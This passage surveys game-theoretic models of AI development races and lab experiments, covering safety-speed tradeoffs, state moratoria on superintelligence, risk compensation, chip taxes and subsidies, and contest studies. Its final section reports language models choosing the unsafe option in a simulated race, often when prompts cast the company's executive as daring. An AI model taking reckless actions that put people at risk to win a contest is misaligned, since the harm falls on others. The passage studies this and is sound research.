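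The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models also choose only how fast to develop. *Racing to Ruin* has no safety work, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms spend. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let firms divide resources between speed and safety, but their firms can't respond to one another over time. If firms had to fund the safety progress that makes pacing possible, each might leave the work to its rival, since both would benefit. An agreement could cover this work too. In Gan's example, if the follower makes a verified commitment to match the leader's safety research, the pause becomes more valuable to both countries and lengthens from about 19 months to 25.5.

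Unlike Fudenberg and Koh's firms, which agree about how dangerous the technology is, the two labs in *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* each have private evidence of danger. They decide whether to share it and whether to start a costly safety project. Each may suspect that the other is exaggerating the risk to slow it down. The labs demand too much evidence before they act because they fear losing their place in the race, so they may not respond jointly even to a compelling warning. A lab that shares only its most alarming evidence can make this worse by giving its rival a reason to distrust the next warning.

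## How the results depend on the difficulty of alignment

When people call alignment hard, they may mean that safety work would slow a team down a great deal, that a team that skips the work will probably cause a disaster, or that no amount of work a team could realistically do would make its system safe. Teams in a race are more tempted to cut safety work if it slows them down a lot, and less tempted if cutting it is very risky. If the work makes no difference to the risk, a team that thinks only of its own payoff has no reason to slow down.

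### Where the models put the difficulty

| Model | Speed that care costs | Danger of cutting safety | Danger that remains despite care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-team example | A lone cutter wins 80% of the time | 20% risk if the winner cut safety | None |
| Armstrong and colleagues | µ, the spread of capability (a smaller µ makes care cost more) | Risk is 1 minus safety | None at full safety |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | µ, together with the decisiveness m | Risk is 1 minus safety | None at full safety |
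| Abraham and colleagues | x, a careful country's chance of beating a faster one | c, a loss to both countries | None |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | 1 − g, the progress a firm gives up by keeping pace with safety | Hazard rate beyond the safe limit | None within the limit |
| Tan | Not included | Not included | 1 − p, the same for both rivals |

Most of these models assume that enough care removes all the danger. Tan's thresholds instead assume that the danger is fixed and equal for both rivals.

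How much caution sets a developer back in the race depends partly on who bears the harm from unsafe AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. But when customers bear the harm, they will pay more for safer AI. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models this case and finds that competition among the businesses that buy AI generally leads the provider to invest more in safety.

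### How much risk makes care worthwhile?

In the two-team example, the prize is 100 and a winner that cut safety has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that leaves both teams with nothing. Now let that chance be d, and suppose the winner takes the whole prize. If its rival is careful, a team expects 80(1 − d) from cutting safety and 50 from being careful, so cutting is better when d is below 37.5%. If its rival cuts safety, the team expects 50(1 − d) from cutting and 20 from being careful, so cutting is better when d is below 60%.

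The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma below 37.5% and a coordination game from there to 60%. Above 60%, care is best whatever the rival does. Sharing the prize lowers both thresholds, and so does a disaster that costs each team something beyond the lost prize:

| Winner's and loser's parts | Further loss to each team in a disaster | Prisoner's dilemma below | Care always best above |
|---|---|---|---|
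| 100 and 0 | 0 | 37.5% | 60% |
| 60 and 40 | 0 | 12.5% | 33% |
| 100 and 0 | 100 | 19% | 43% |
| 100 and 0 | 400 | 7.5% | 23% |
| 60 and 40 | 100 | 4.7% | 16% |

The further loss has a weaker effect on the upper threshold because a careful team prevents a disaster only in the races it wins, and it wins only a fifth of the time against a careless team.

A 60/40 split stops the game from being a prisoner's dilemma if the risk from cutting safety is between 12.5% and 60%. At lower risks, the split has to be more even. At a risk of 5%, for example, the winner's share has to be below about 54%.

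While both teams cut safety, the overall chance of disaster equals d. Once d is high enough to make them careful, it drops to zero. In the winner-take-all race, the highest risk is just under 60%, when each team expects the other to cut safety. With the 60/40 split, the highest risk is about 33%. A moderately dangerous technology can therefore be more likely to cause a disaster than a very dangerous one, provided the teams know how dangerous it is. A team that believes the risk is 10% when it is really 70% will still cut safety.

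### When care does little

So far, a careful winner has never caused a disaster. Suppose it does so half the time, because alignment is hard even for a team that tries. Two careful teams then expect 25 each. If the risk from cutting is 60%, a lone cutter expects 32, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again, although 60% was enough to make both teams careful when care removed all the danger. The decisive quantity is how much more often a careful winner's system works:

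| Careful winner's risk | Cutting is better against a careful rival if its risk is below | Care always best if the risk from cutting is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.5% | 60% |
| 20% | 50% | 68% |
| 50% | 69% | 80% |

If careful and careless winners are equally likely to cause a disaster, the risk doesn't affect whether a team does better by cutting corners on safety. Suppose the winner's share is W and the chance of disaster is d. A team that alone cuts corners expects (20 + 0.6W)(1 − d), while two careful teams expect 50(1 − d) each. Cutting corners is therefore better whenever W is above 50, for any d below 1. Adding a further loss in a disaster doesn't change this, because each team faces the same chance of that loss whether or not it cuts corners.

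The models disagree about whether the prospect of a worse disaster restrains a race, largely because they differ on whether a team's own caution reduces the risk. In Tan's payoffs, waiting doesn't reduce the expected loss. In Abraham and colleagues' model, care reduces it only if the rival is careful too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's own restraint can reduce the hazard, so a higher hazard favours pacing. A warning about catastrophe is therefore likely to slow a team only if the team thinks its own caution would help.

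### Would two states choose to pause?

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all economically important kinds of thinking. Roussel and colleagues ask when a moratorium on developing it would serve the interests of two rival states. Each state can race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its system completely safe. A pause doesn't end the contest, and one of the states still wins eventually. The result depends on four quantities:

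- the winner's advantage a, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the loser gets nothing);
- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard;
- technological uncertainty σ, which makes the outcome depend more on luck;
- the cost of lost control C, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. At C = 0, a catastrophe is no worse than losing a winner-take-all race.

Let d be the risk from racing, and let ℓ be a state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the state does better by pausing too when C is at least

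(a/d)(1 − exp(−d/σ))ℓ − 1.

If its rival races, pausing is better when C is at least

((1 − d)a/d)(exp(d/σ) − 1)ℓ − 1.

With d = 15%, σ = 0.1 and evenly matched states in a winner-take-all race, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a coordination game. Above 8.9, each state pauses regardless of what the other does.

Roussel and colleagues call these outcomes the worlds of Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. When the states are unequal, a fourth world appears, called Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. The formulas give these ranges of C:

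| Capability gap | Leader's chance if both pause | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | – | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | – | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | Below 1.4 | – | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 95% | – | – | Below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

A moderate gap makes a joint pause much easier to guarantee, because the leader is willing to pause even if the laggard races. The laggard then knows it can secure a joint pause by holding back. But it also has less to lose by gambling, so C has to be fairly high before it holds back.

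A pause becomes possible at one threshold of harm from lost control and certain at a higher one. For evenly matched states, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. Adding luck by doubling σ to 0.2 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2. Both changes make a pause possible at about the same level of harm, but added luck makes it certain at a much lower level.

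### Is 15% the right risk?

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys. They report that the median forecast for human extinction is often around 5%, but that between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale. An older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. These surveys estimate how AI will turn out overall, but the 15% should measure the extra risk a state takes by racing instead of pausing.

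In the formulas, a higher d makes racing faster as well as more dangerous, because a state that accepts a 15% risk gains 0.15 in capability over a state that pauses. The next table separates these effects for evenly matched states in a winner-take-all race. The last two columns change the risk but keep a lone racer's chance of winning at 82%.

| Risk from racing | Lone racer wins | Pause possible if C is above | Pause certain if C is above | Pause possible, speed held fixed | Pause certain, speed held fixed |
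|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62% | 2.9 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 32 |
| 15% | 82% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 95% | 0.6 | 21 | 0.3 | 3.1 |

In the original model, a higher risk makes a pause easier to agree on but harder to guarantee, because a state that pauses alone is almost certain to lose. If the risk rises but the speed gained by racing stays the same, both thresholds fall. Anyone who disputes the 15% risk therefore also has to say whether that speed would change with it.

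The results depend even more on the assumption that a pause removes all risk. If a state that paused still had a 10% chance of losing control, compared with 15% for one that raced, the thresholds would rise from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 6 and 29. Because a pause would prevent only a third of the danger, states would need to consider a catastrophe many times worse than defeat before a pause was certain.

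Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit. This evidence shows growing concern, but C is the cost relative to the value of winning, and governments may now expect more from winning too. Abraham and colleagues cite the White House's July 2025 action plan, *Winning the Race*, as a sign of how much the United States values leadership in AI.

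The model's binary choice also leaves out the case where a state keeps developing but spends more on safety. The race ends as soon as one state succeeds, so the model also omits the case where a loser still builds its own system and loses control of it. Roussel and colleagues list both cases as possible extensions.

### The case for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race for superintelligence between the United States and China would be a trust dilemma, which is another name for a coordination game. They start from two assumptions that people often use to justify racing: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care above all about their own survival.

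They argue that, on those assumptions, racing is dangerous even for the state that is ahead. A nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its ability to deter an attack might strike data centres or chip factories before the project is finished. If the project succeeds, the state could lose control of a system stronger than any army. If it keeps control, the few people who command the system could overthrow their own government. Each state would therefore prefer that neither built superintelligence, and would build it only if it expected the other to do so.

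Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. They argue that a decisive advantage would require a very sudden leap in capability, since rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress. A sudden leap would also leave little time to develop new methods of control. If they are right, winner-take-all prizes and hard alignment tend to occur together, because both result from fast progress. The link isn't certain, since AI that speeds up its own development might also speed up safety research.

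In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state concerned only with survival would go ahead. Such a state would hold back only if an agreement made it more than 90% sure that China wouldn't build superintelligence. If the chance of losing control were 40%, it would need to be only 60% sure. The possibility of war or a coup at home would further lower how sure it needed to be.

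Katzke and Futerman's payoff table suggests a much easier problem, but it seems to contain an error. As printed, a state that cooperates alone gets 2 and a state that defects alone gets 0, so cooperation is best whatever the other state does. Swapping those two numbers gives the trust dilemma the text describes. Mutual cooperation is worth 10 to each state and mutual defection 1, so a state would cooperate if it thought the other was more than 11% likely to do so. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. That follows from the corrected table, but not from the example with China.

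This result depends heavily on the assumption that states seek only survival. A state that also values supremacy would gain from building alone, and if that gain outweighed the dangers, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's hope that democracies will use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which a rival could easily read as a wish for more than survival.

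*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns of war and loss of control, and adds the risk that the United States would lose the race. It argues that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If so, China's expectations may still be open to influence, which matters a great deal in a trust dilemma but very little in a prisoner's dilemma.

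### Profits on the way to AGI

Suppose that in Abraham and colleagues' one-round model, the winner gets 100, the loser gets nothing, and a careful country has a 20% chance of beating an accelerating one. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if c, the shared loss from acceleration, is below 30, and a coordination game if c is above 30.

The model assumes that the careful pace never causes the loss and that a second accelerating country doesn't add to it. Changing either assumption changes the result. If AGI is equally dangerous at the careful pace, c appears in every outcome and cancels, so each country accelerates however large c is. If each country's loss is at least 30 greater when both accelerate than when only one does, a country does better by staying careful even when its rival is racing. Abraham and colleagues mention this second possibility among their paper's limitations.

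They also extend the model to many rounds, in which AGI may or may not arrive and both countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Let q be the chance that AGI arrives in a given year. If both countries choose a pace once and keep to it, mutual care is an equilibrium when

(q/(1 − q)) × (30 − c)

is less than the extra yearly income that a country earns by being careful instead of accelerating alone. If c is 20 and q is 10%, care has to earn about 1.1 more a year. If q is 50%, it has to earn 10 more. When AGI seems distant, modest everyday benefits from safer products can therefore outweigh the temptation to race for it.

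Everyday income can also work against care. If c is 40, the danger is great enough to allow cooperation in the one-round game. But with q at 10%, cooperation breaks down if accelerating alone earns only about 1.1 more a year. With q at 50%, it would have to earn 10 more. The final stakes matter more as AGI approaches, and they favour care only if c is above 30, so cooperation gets easier only if the danger is that great.

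Both countries in this model agree on every number, including c, which seems unlikely given how widely researchers disagree. A later RAND paper by Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds existential risks that accumulate over time and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

### Why better safety methods may not make a race safer

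If alignment becomes easier, teams can use the improvement to reduce risk or to build something more capable at the same risk. The second choice is called risk compensation. Robert Trager and colleagues began studying it in AI races in 2021 with a safety–performance model, and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the results.

A simple version shows how the improvement can disappear completely. Two firms compete for a single prize, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. Each point of performance adds one percentage point to the risk that the firm's system causes a disaster if it wins. In equilibrium, both firms choose a performance of 33 and a risk of 33%. If a breakthrough halves the risk added by each point, both firms choose a performance of 67, and the risk is still 33%. The risk stays the same because,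 both before and after the breakthrough, raising performance by 1% when the risk is near 33% increases a firm's chance of winning by the same proportion as it reduces the chance that its system won't cause a disaster.

The breakthrough gives society a more capable system at the same risk. Dividing the prize lowers the risk. With a 60/40 split, the firms choose a risk of 14% both before and after the breakthrough.

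Firms stop offsetting safety improvements when they can't raise performance any further, a limit that Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary. If the highest performance anyone can build is 80, the risk stays at 33% until each point of performance adds less than about 0.42 percentage points of risk. Below that, every improvement lowers the total risk, which falls to 20% when each point adds 0.25 percentage points. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, because they will already be at the boundary. Companies that are holding back for safety's sake have room to speed up, which could offset the benefit of the research.

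This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which reducing how much safety slows teams down always lowers the risk, unless the risk is already zero. In that model, a completely careless team's top performance is fixed, and a better safety method helps careful teams get closer to it. In the example above, the method raises the performance that firms can reach at any given risk, so they gain more from carelessness than before. Safety research is therefore more likely to make a race safer if it narrows the performance gap between careful and careless systems than if it improves the performance of both.

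The risk can even rise. If a firm's chance of winning depended on the difference between the two firms' performances instead of their ratio, the same breakthrough could raise the risk from 33% to 67%. Modeling Cooperation considers such reversals very unlikely in practice, because they require both a method that works at every level of performance and a particular kind of contest. Stafford and colleagues also find reversals in races where states had been avoiding the most dangerous version of a technology. In Gan's model, labs also speed up when safety research becomes more productive, but the risk still falls overall.

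Evidence from actual AI companies is limited. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests one case, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method makes AI more reliable, so it may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable and perhaps more dangerous models, but nobody can observe what those labs would have released without it.

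### Cheaper chips and subsidies for safety

Computing power can go into making a system safer or making it more capable. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask how its price affects the balance. In their model,

performance = B × (computing power used for performance)^β,

odds of safety = A × (computing power used for safety)^α / performance^θ.

Odds of 3 mean a 75% chance that a firm's system is safe. The formulas include several kinds of difficulty. A low A means safety takes a lot of effort, a low α means extra effort helps little, and a high θ means safety quickly gets harder as performance rises. If θ is below zero, more capable systems are easier to make safe.

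Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a firm doubles both kinds of spending on computing power. If θ is 0.5, its odds of safety rise by about 19%. If θ is 1, they stay the same, and if θ is 2, they fall by about 29%. Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical firms, more expensive computing power makes the race safer only if θ is above α/β, which is 1 here. A tax on chips would therefore make the race safer if safety gets harder fast enough as systems improve. Otherwise it would make the race more dangerous, because firms would cut back on safety work that had been keeping up with those improvements.

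A very large subsidy to one firm makes the race almost perfectly safe, because the other firm can't compete and the favoured firm can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy may just help the favoured firm build a more capable and more dangerous system. The result for large subsidies depends on firms wanting performance only to win. A firm that earned more from a better system would keep improving performance even without a serious rival.

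Jensen and colleagues find that, if only the winner can cause a disaster, a government should subsidize the more careful firm when the firms disagree enough about how hard safety is. A firm that thinks safety is trivial will neglect it, so helping its rival is better. When the disagreement is smaller, subsidizing the less careful firm may do more good. This can also be true when one firm considers a disaster worse than the other does. Subsidizing the more worried firm leads its rival to cut safety to keep up. If the less worried firm gets the subsidy, it can afford more safety, and the more worried firm is reluctant to respond by taking risks.

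Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them. Firms in the model buy only computing power, so the model leaves out a shortage of safety researchers, which cheaper chips wouldn't fix. To use the results, a government would need to know α, β and θ for real AI systems. There is good evidence on how performance grows with computing power, but Jensen and colleagues found far less research on how safety grows with it, so a government couldn't yet tell whether a chip tax would make a race safer or more dangerous.

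## Experiments with people and language models

In race models, players know their own interests and act on them. Economists have tested this assumption in laboratory contests for decades, and two studies in 2026 tested it in games designed to resemble an AI race. The contest experiments compare different ways of dividing the prize. Only the AI-race experiments include a decision about safety, and they use the same prize rule throughout.

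### Single and shared prizes in the laboratory

In *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020) had 144 Purdue University students play three kinds of contest. Each student played 20 rounds of each kind, against a new random opponent every round. Both players started each round with 100 francs of an invented currency, worth $2.50, and competed for a prize of another 100 francs. Each chose an effort from 0 to 100. The cost in francs was the effort squared, divided by 100, so an effort of 50 cost 25 francs.

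A computer multiplied each player's effort by a random number to get a performance. The number lay between 0.5 and 1.5 in half the sessions and between 0 and 2 in the other half, where luck mattered more. In the first kind of contest, the better performer took the whole prize. In the second, a lottery decided who took it, and each player's chance of winning was its share of the total performance. In the third, each player received that share of the prize.

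| Contest | Luck | Predicted effort | Actual effort | Predicted average gain | Actual average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better performer takes all | Low | 70.7 | 62.4 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Better performer takes all | High | 50.0 | 51.2 | 25.0 | 20.8 |
| Lottery | Low | 34.6 | 51.3 | 38.0 | 19.7 |
| Lottery | High | 31.1 | 46.1 | 40.3 | 25.8 |
| Proportional shares | Low | 34.6 | 45.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
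| Proportional shares | High | 31.1 | 42.4 | 40.3 | 28.9 |

Theory predicts the same effort in the lottery as under proportional shares, because both pay the same on average. But the students put in 12% less effort under proportional shares when luck played a small role, and 8% less when it played a large one. Their costs fell by more than their effort, by 24% and 13%, because each additional unit of effort cost more than the last.

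Effort fell more relative to the contest that the better performer always won, by 28% with low luck and 17% with high luck. The theoretical predictions were falls of 51% and 38%, so the students reduced their effort as predicted, but only by about half as much. This comparison also combines two changes, because proportional shares both give the loser something and make a small lead less decisive.

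A fixed second prize should reduce effort in a contest more than proportional shares do. The dissertation *Essays on experimental investigation of lottery contests* compared one grand prize with two equal prizes and with two unequal prizes. The grand prize drew the most effort, as theory predicts, and the two equal prizes drew the least.

Sharing the prize does not reduce spending in every experiment. In *Resource allocation contests*, Shupp, Sheremeta and colleagues (2013) compared a single prize, several prizes and a proportional split, with rules chosen so that risk-neutral players would spend the same in all three. Participants spent least in the single-prize contest. Fear of losing money may be part of the reason, because people's attitudes to losses helped to predict their spending in the single-prize and multiple-prize contests, where losses were likely, but not under the proportional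 split, where they were unlikely.

Sharing the prize can also attract more competitors. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010), in *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, found that proportional prizes drew more entrants than a winner-take-all tournament and produced more total achievement, because they discouraged weaker contestants less. In an AI race, the extra entrants would be a drawback if they made the race more dangerous, even if each team raced less hard.

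### Why people overspend

In the low-luck lottery, each player would spend 12 francs in equilibrium, but the students spent about 30. Under proportional shares they spent about 23, still nearly double the prediction. Economists call this overbidding and find it in almost every experiment of this kind.

One reason is that people enjoy winning. Near the end of each session, Cason and colleagues ran a contest with no prize money. Nearly 60% of the students still made some effort to win it. In the contests for money, the 15 who tried hardest in this one also made about nine points more effort than the others.

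The pleasure of winning widens the gap between winning and losing, much as enmity does, and dividing the money differently doesn't remove it. But this pleasure can't explain all of the overbidding. To account for the average effort in the low-luck lottery, it would have to be worth about 120 francs, more than the prize itself. Yet when the prize was worth nothing, about two thirds of the students made an effort of 10 or less, which cost at most one franc.

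Mistakes are another likely cause, especially when they reduce earnings only slightly. Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy (2014), in *Overbidding and overspreading in rent-seeking experiments*, had 144 students compete in groups of four for 80 francs, worth £2. Some groups competed in a lottery and others for proportional shares. For half the groups in each format, every unit of effort cost the same, and for the other half, the cost rose with the square of effort. The equilibrium effort was 15 in all four versions.

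Suppose three players choose an effort of 15 and the fourth mistakenly chooses 25. If every unit of effort costs the same, the fourth player loses only 1.4 francs on average from the mistake, less than 4 pence. If costs rise with the square of effort, the player loses 4.8 francs. Under these rising costs, average effort was more than 11 units lower when the prize was shared than when it was awarded by lottery, and its excess over the equilibrium was about a third as large. When every unit cost the same, sharing made no statistically significant difference. With practice, overbidding fell a little during the first 15 rounds and then mostly levelled off.

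The race models calculate risk by assuming that every player follows the equilibrium strategy exactly. The experiments support several predictions about the direction of effects, such as that people try less hard when luck matters more, but they give much less support to the predicted sizes of those effects. If the leaders of AI companies overvalue winning as these students did, a race could be more reckless than the models predict, and a prize split calculated to be just enough to make teams careful might not be enough.

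### The game behind the AI experiments

Both AI-race experiments adapt the model in *To regulate or not*, by Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts. Two teams must complete the same number of development steps, and at each step they work either safely, which costs extra, or unsafely, which is faster. At every step, the teams also split income in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a large final prize, and if they tie, each gets half. A team that has worked unsafely may suffer a setback that wipes out its own earnings but not its rival's. The chance of a setback is proportional to the fraction of the team's steps that were unsafe.

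The model doesn't assume that teams calculate their best choice. Instead, it follows a population, usually of 100 players, who copy success. A player compares its average payoff with another's and may switch to the other's strategy. If the other earns d more, the chance of switching is

1/(1 + exp(−βd)),

where β measures how strongly payoffs guide imitation. At β = 0, the choice is a coin toss. At β = 0.1, a player copies somebody who earns 10 more 73% of the time. Now and then a player tries a strategy at random, and imitation then either spreads it or eliminates it.

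Suppose unsafe work is 50% faster, the risk of a setback is 60% for a team that is always unsafe, and the final prize is so large that income along the way hardly matters. If the prize is worth 100 for each step of a safe race, a player's average payoff per step is:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player always safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Player always unsafe** | 60 | 30 |

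This is a prisoner's dilemma. In a population that is half safe and half unsafe, safe players average a payoff of 25 and unsafe players 45, so unsafe play spreads. If the risk is 90%, unsafe players average about 11, so safe play spreads.

If unsafe work is s times as fast as safe work, imitation favours unsafe play when the risk is below 1 − 1/(3s), which is 78% here. But the teams earn more when all are unsafe than when all are safe only if the risk is below 1 − 1/s, or 33%. Between 33% and 78%, imitation therefore leaves all the teams worse off than if all were safe. With five teams, the upper level rises to 94%, because one unsafe team can take the prize from all the others. These comparisons count only the teams' earnings, so unsafe work could be bad for the public even when the risk is below 33%.

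Some players in the model start safe and then copy their rival's last move. This strategy doesn't protect them in a short race, because an unsafe rival gets ahead at the first step and stays there. It helps when the final prize is so distant that income along the way matters more. With the step payoffs that the experiments later used, players who are always safe spread at the expense of unsafe players only if the risk is above 64%. The threshold falls to 25% for players who copy their rival, because after the first step the rival no longer gains from being faster.

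In the original model, any player can meet any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* places the players in a network, where each competes only with its neighbours. If a few players have many more connections than the rest, unsafe play becomes rarer under almost all conditions. A grid in which everyone has four neighbours hardly changes the results.

### People in the race

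Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned the model into an online game for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, and 340 completed the study. Each participant played a company with one rival and could see the rival's past choices and progress. A race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

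In each round, a safe choice moved a company forward by one step and an unsafe choice by one and a half. The companies also earned points:

| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Company safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Company unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies received 50 each. A company that won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of the company's choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

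From the second round on, participants chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that the 90% group would be more careful than the 60% group, but it wasn't. They had also expected participants' general appetite for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe choices, but found no such link.

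The 10% group was added later. Its members chose the unsafe option more often, but 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. In analyses that adjust for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk, the differences between the groups aren't statistically significant.

A high maximum risk mainly hurts companies that make repeated unsafe choices, which makes the weak response to it less surprising. Against a rival that is always safe, a company needs only one unsafe choice to win. In a nine-round race with a maximum of 90%, that choice carries a 10% risk of a setback and raises the company's average earnings from 59 points to about 99.

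The rival's last move was a better predictor of what people did. Participants' odds of choosing the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high after the rival made an unsafe move as after a safe one, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. This may be partly because some pairs were more careless than others from the start. In an analysis that allows for lasting differences between pairs, participants who had just played safe had only 1.3 times the odds of choosing the unsafe option after a rival's unsafe move, compared with a safe one, and this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

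The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both companies had just been safe, each extra step of lead lowered a participant's odds of choosing the unsafe option by about a quarter, which was barely statistically significant. When the participant had just been unsafe, a larger lead was instead estimated to raise those odds. But companies usually get ahead by being unsafe, so the leaders include many people who were already inclined to be unsafe, which could hide part of the effect. The analyses of position and of the rival's last move were also exploratory, since Fernández Domingos and Han turned to them after their planned tests had found nothing.

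The rules give a trailing company a reason to be unsafe. Only a company that wins or ties can suffer a setback, so one that expects to lose can collect the higher income from unsafe steps at no risk. By contrast, the laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model takes risks because losing is nearly as bad for it as a disaster.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, a larger team that again included Fernández Domingos and Han gave the game to language models. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compared seven models with the people from the earlier experiment. These are the rates of unsafe choices over the first five rounds:

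| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The players behaved very differently from one another in ways the averages don't show. GPT-5-nano was mostly safe whatever the maximum risk was. Claude Opus 5 was almost always unsafe when the maximum was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. The Gemini models became more careful as the maximum rose, but even at 90% they were unsafe more than half the time. A computer program that grouped similar races found eleven patterns of play, and people used all of them while Claude Opus 5 used only two.

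With strong selection, the imitation model predicts that unsafe choices will drop from 98% to 2% as the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%, but people showed no such drop. Fernández Domingos and Han could fit the model to the players' behaviour only by adding a lot of randomness. As with overbidding, real players respond less sharply than theory predicts, so a calculated threshold probably marks the middle of a gradual change in behaviour.

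Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, all played by copies of the same model:

| Model | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% unsafe | 27% unsafe | 22% unsafe |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% unsafe | 87% unsafe | 84% unsafe |

These figures don't isolate the effect of adding rivals, because each company's income changes too. The companies share a fixed income of 4 points per step, and safe work costs each of them 1 point. If all work safely, each gains about 0.33 points per step with three companies, breaks even with four, and loses 0.2 with five. Safe work is therefore harder to afford in a larger group, regardless of the pressure to win.

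A company's position in the race had no consistent effect on how often it acted unsafely. With no special instructions, GPT-5-nano acted unsafely 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the instructions described the company's executive as willing to take risks, the model acted unsafely 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that the order reversed because companies that often act unsafely move ahead faster, and so are more likely to be in the lead.

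The instructions had a much larger effect than position did. Changing the executive's description from the most cautious to the most daring raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's appetite for risk was almost unrelated to how they played. A description in a prompt works as an instruction to the model, so it isn't a good substitute for a person's temperament.

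It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17%. Its share of unsafe choices ranged from zero to about a third, depending on the story used to present the same game. The larger models may understand the game much better, but without the same test nobody can tell whether they made a safe choice out of caution, because they miscalculated, or because of the word "safe".

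### What a test of sharing would need

Neither AI-race experiment varied how the prize was divided. The leader won all 100 points unless there was a tie, in which case the tied companies split the points. The experimental evidence that sharing makes competitors hold back therefore comes from the older contests. Participants in those contests could hold back only by spending less, and had no option to spend more on safety instead.

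Researchers could test the idea in the online game by changing one rule so that the loser gets part of the prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, a single unsafe choice against a rival that is always safe raises a company's average earnings by 44 points. If the loser received 40 of the 100 points, that gain would fall to about 7, while two careful companies would still expect 59 points each. Comparing people's choices under the two rules would show whether the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes affects their decisions when safety is at stake.

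A second change would be to make both players lose from a disaster. In the current game, the rival loses nothing from a setback. *To regulate or not* finds in its supplement that sharing the loss makes little difference in a short winner-take-all race, because the rival of an unsafe winner has almost nothing left to lose. It could matter more if the loser received part of the prize. Sharing the loss could also show whether people are more reluctant to ruin somebody else than to gamble with their own earnings, or whether they take more risks when somebody else bears part of the loss.

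The small stakes are harder to fix. Participants in the online race could earn a bonus of at most £5, and losing that is not comparable to a catastrophe. Enjoyment of winning, curiosity and boredom can easily matter more than the money. Larger stakes might make people more careful, but they might also come with larger budgets, and people in contest experiments tend to overspend more when their budgets are large relative to the prize. It is therefore unclear whether experiments with small stakes overstate or understate how careful people would be with more to lose.

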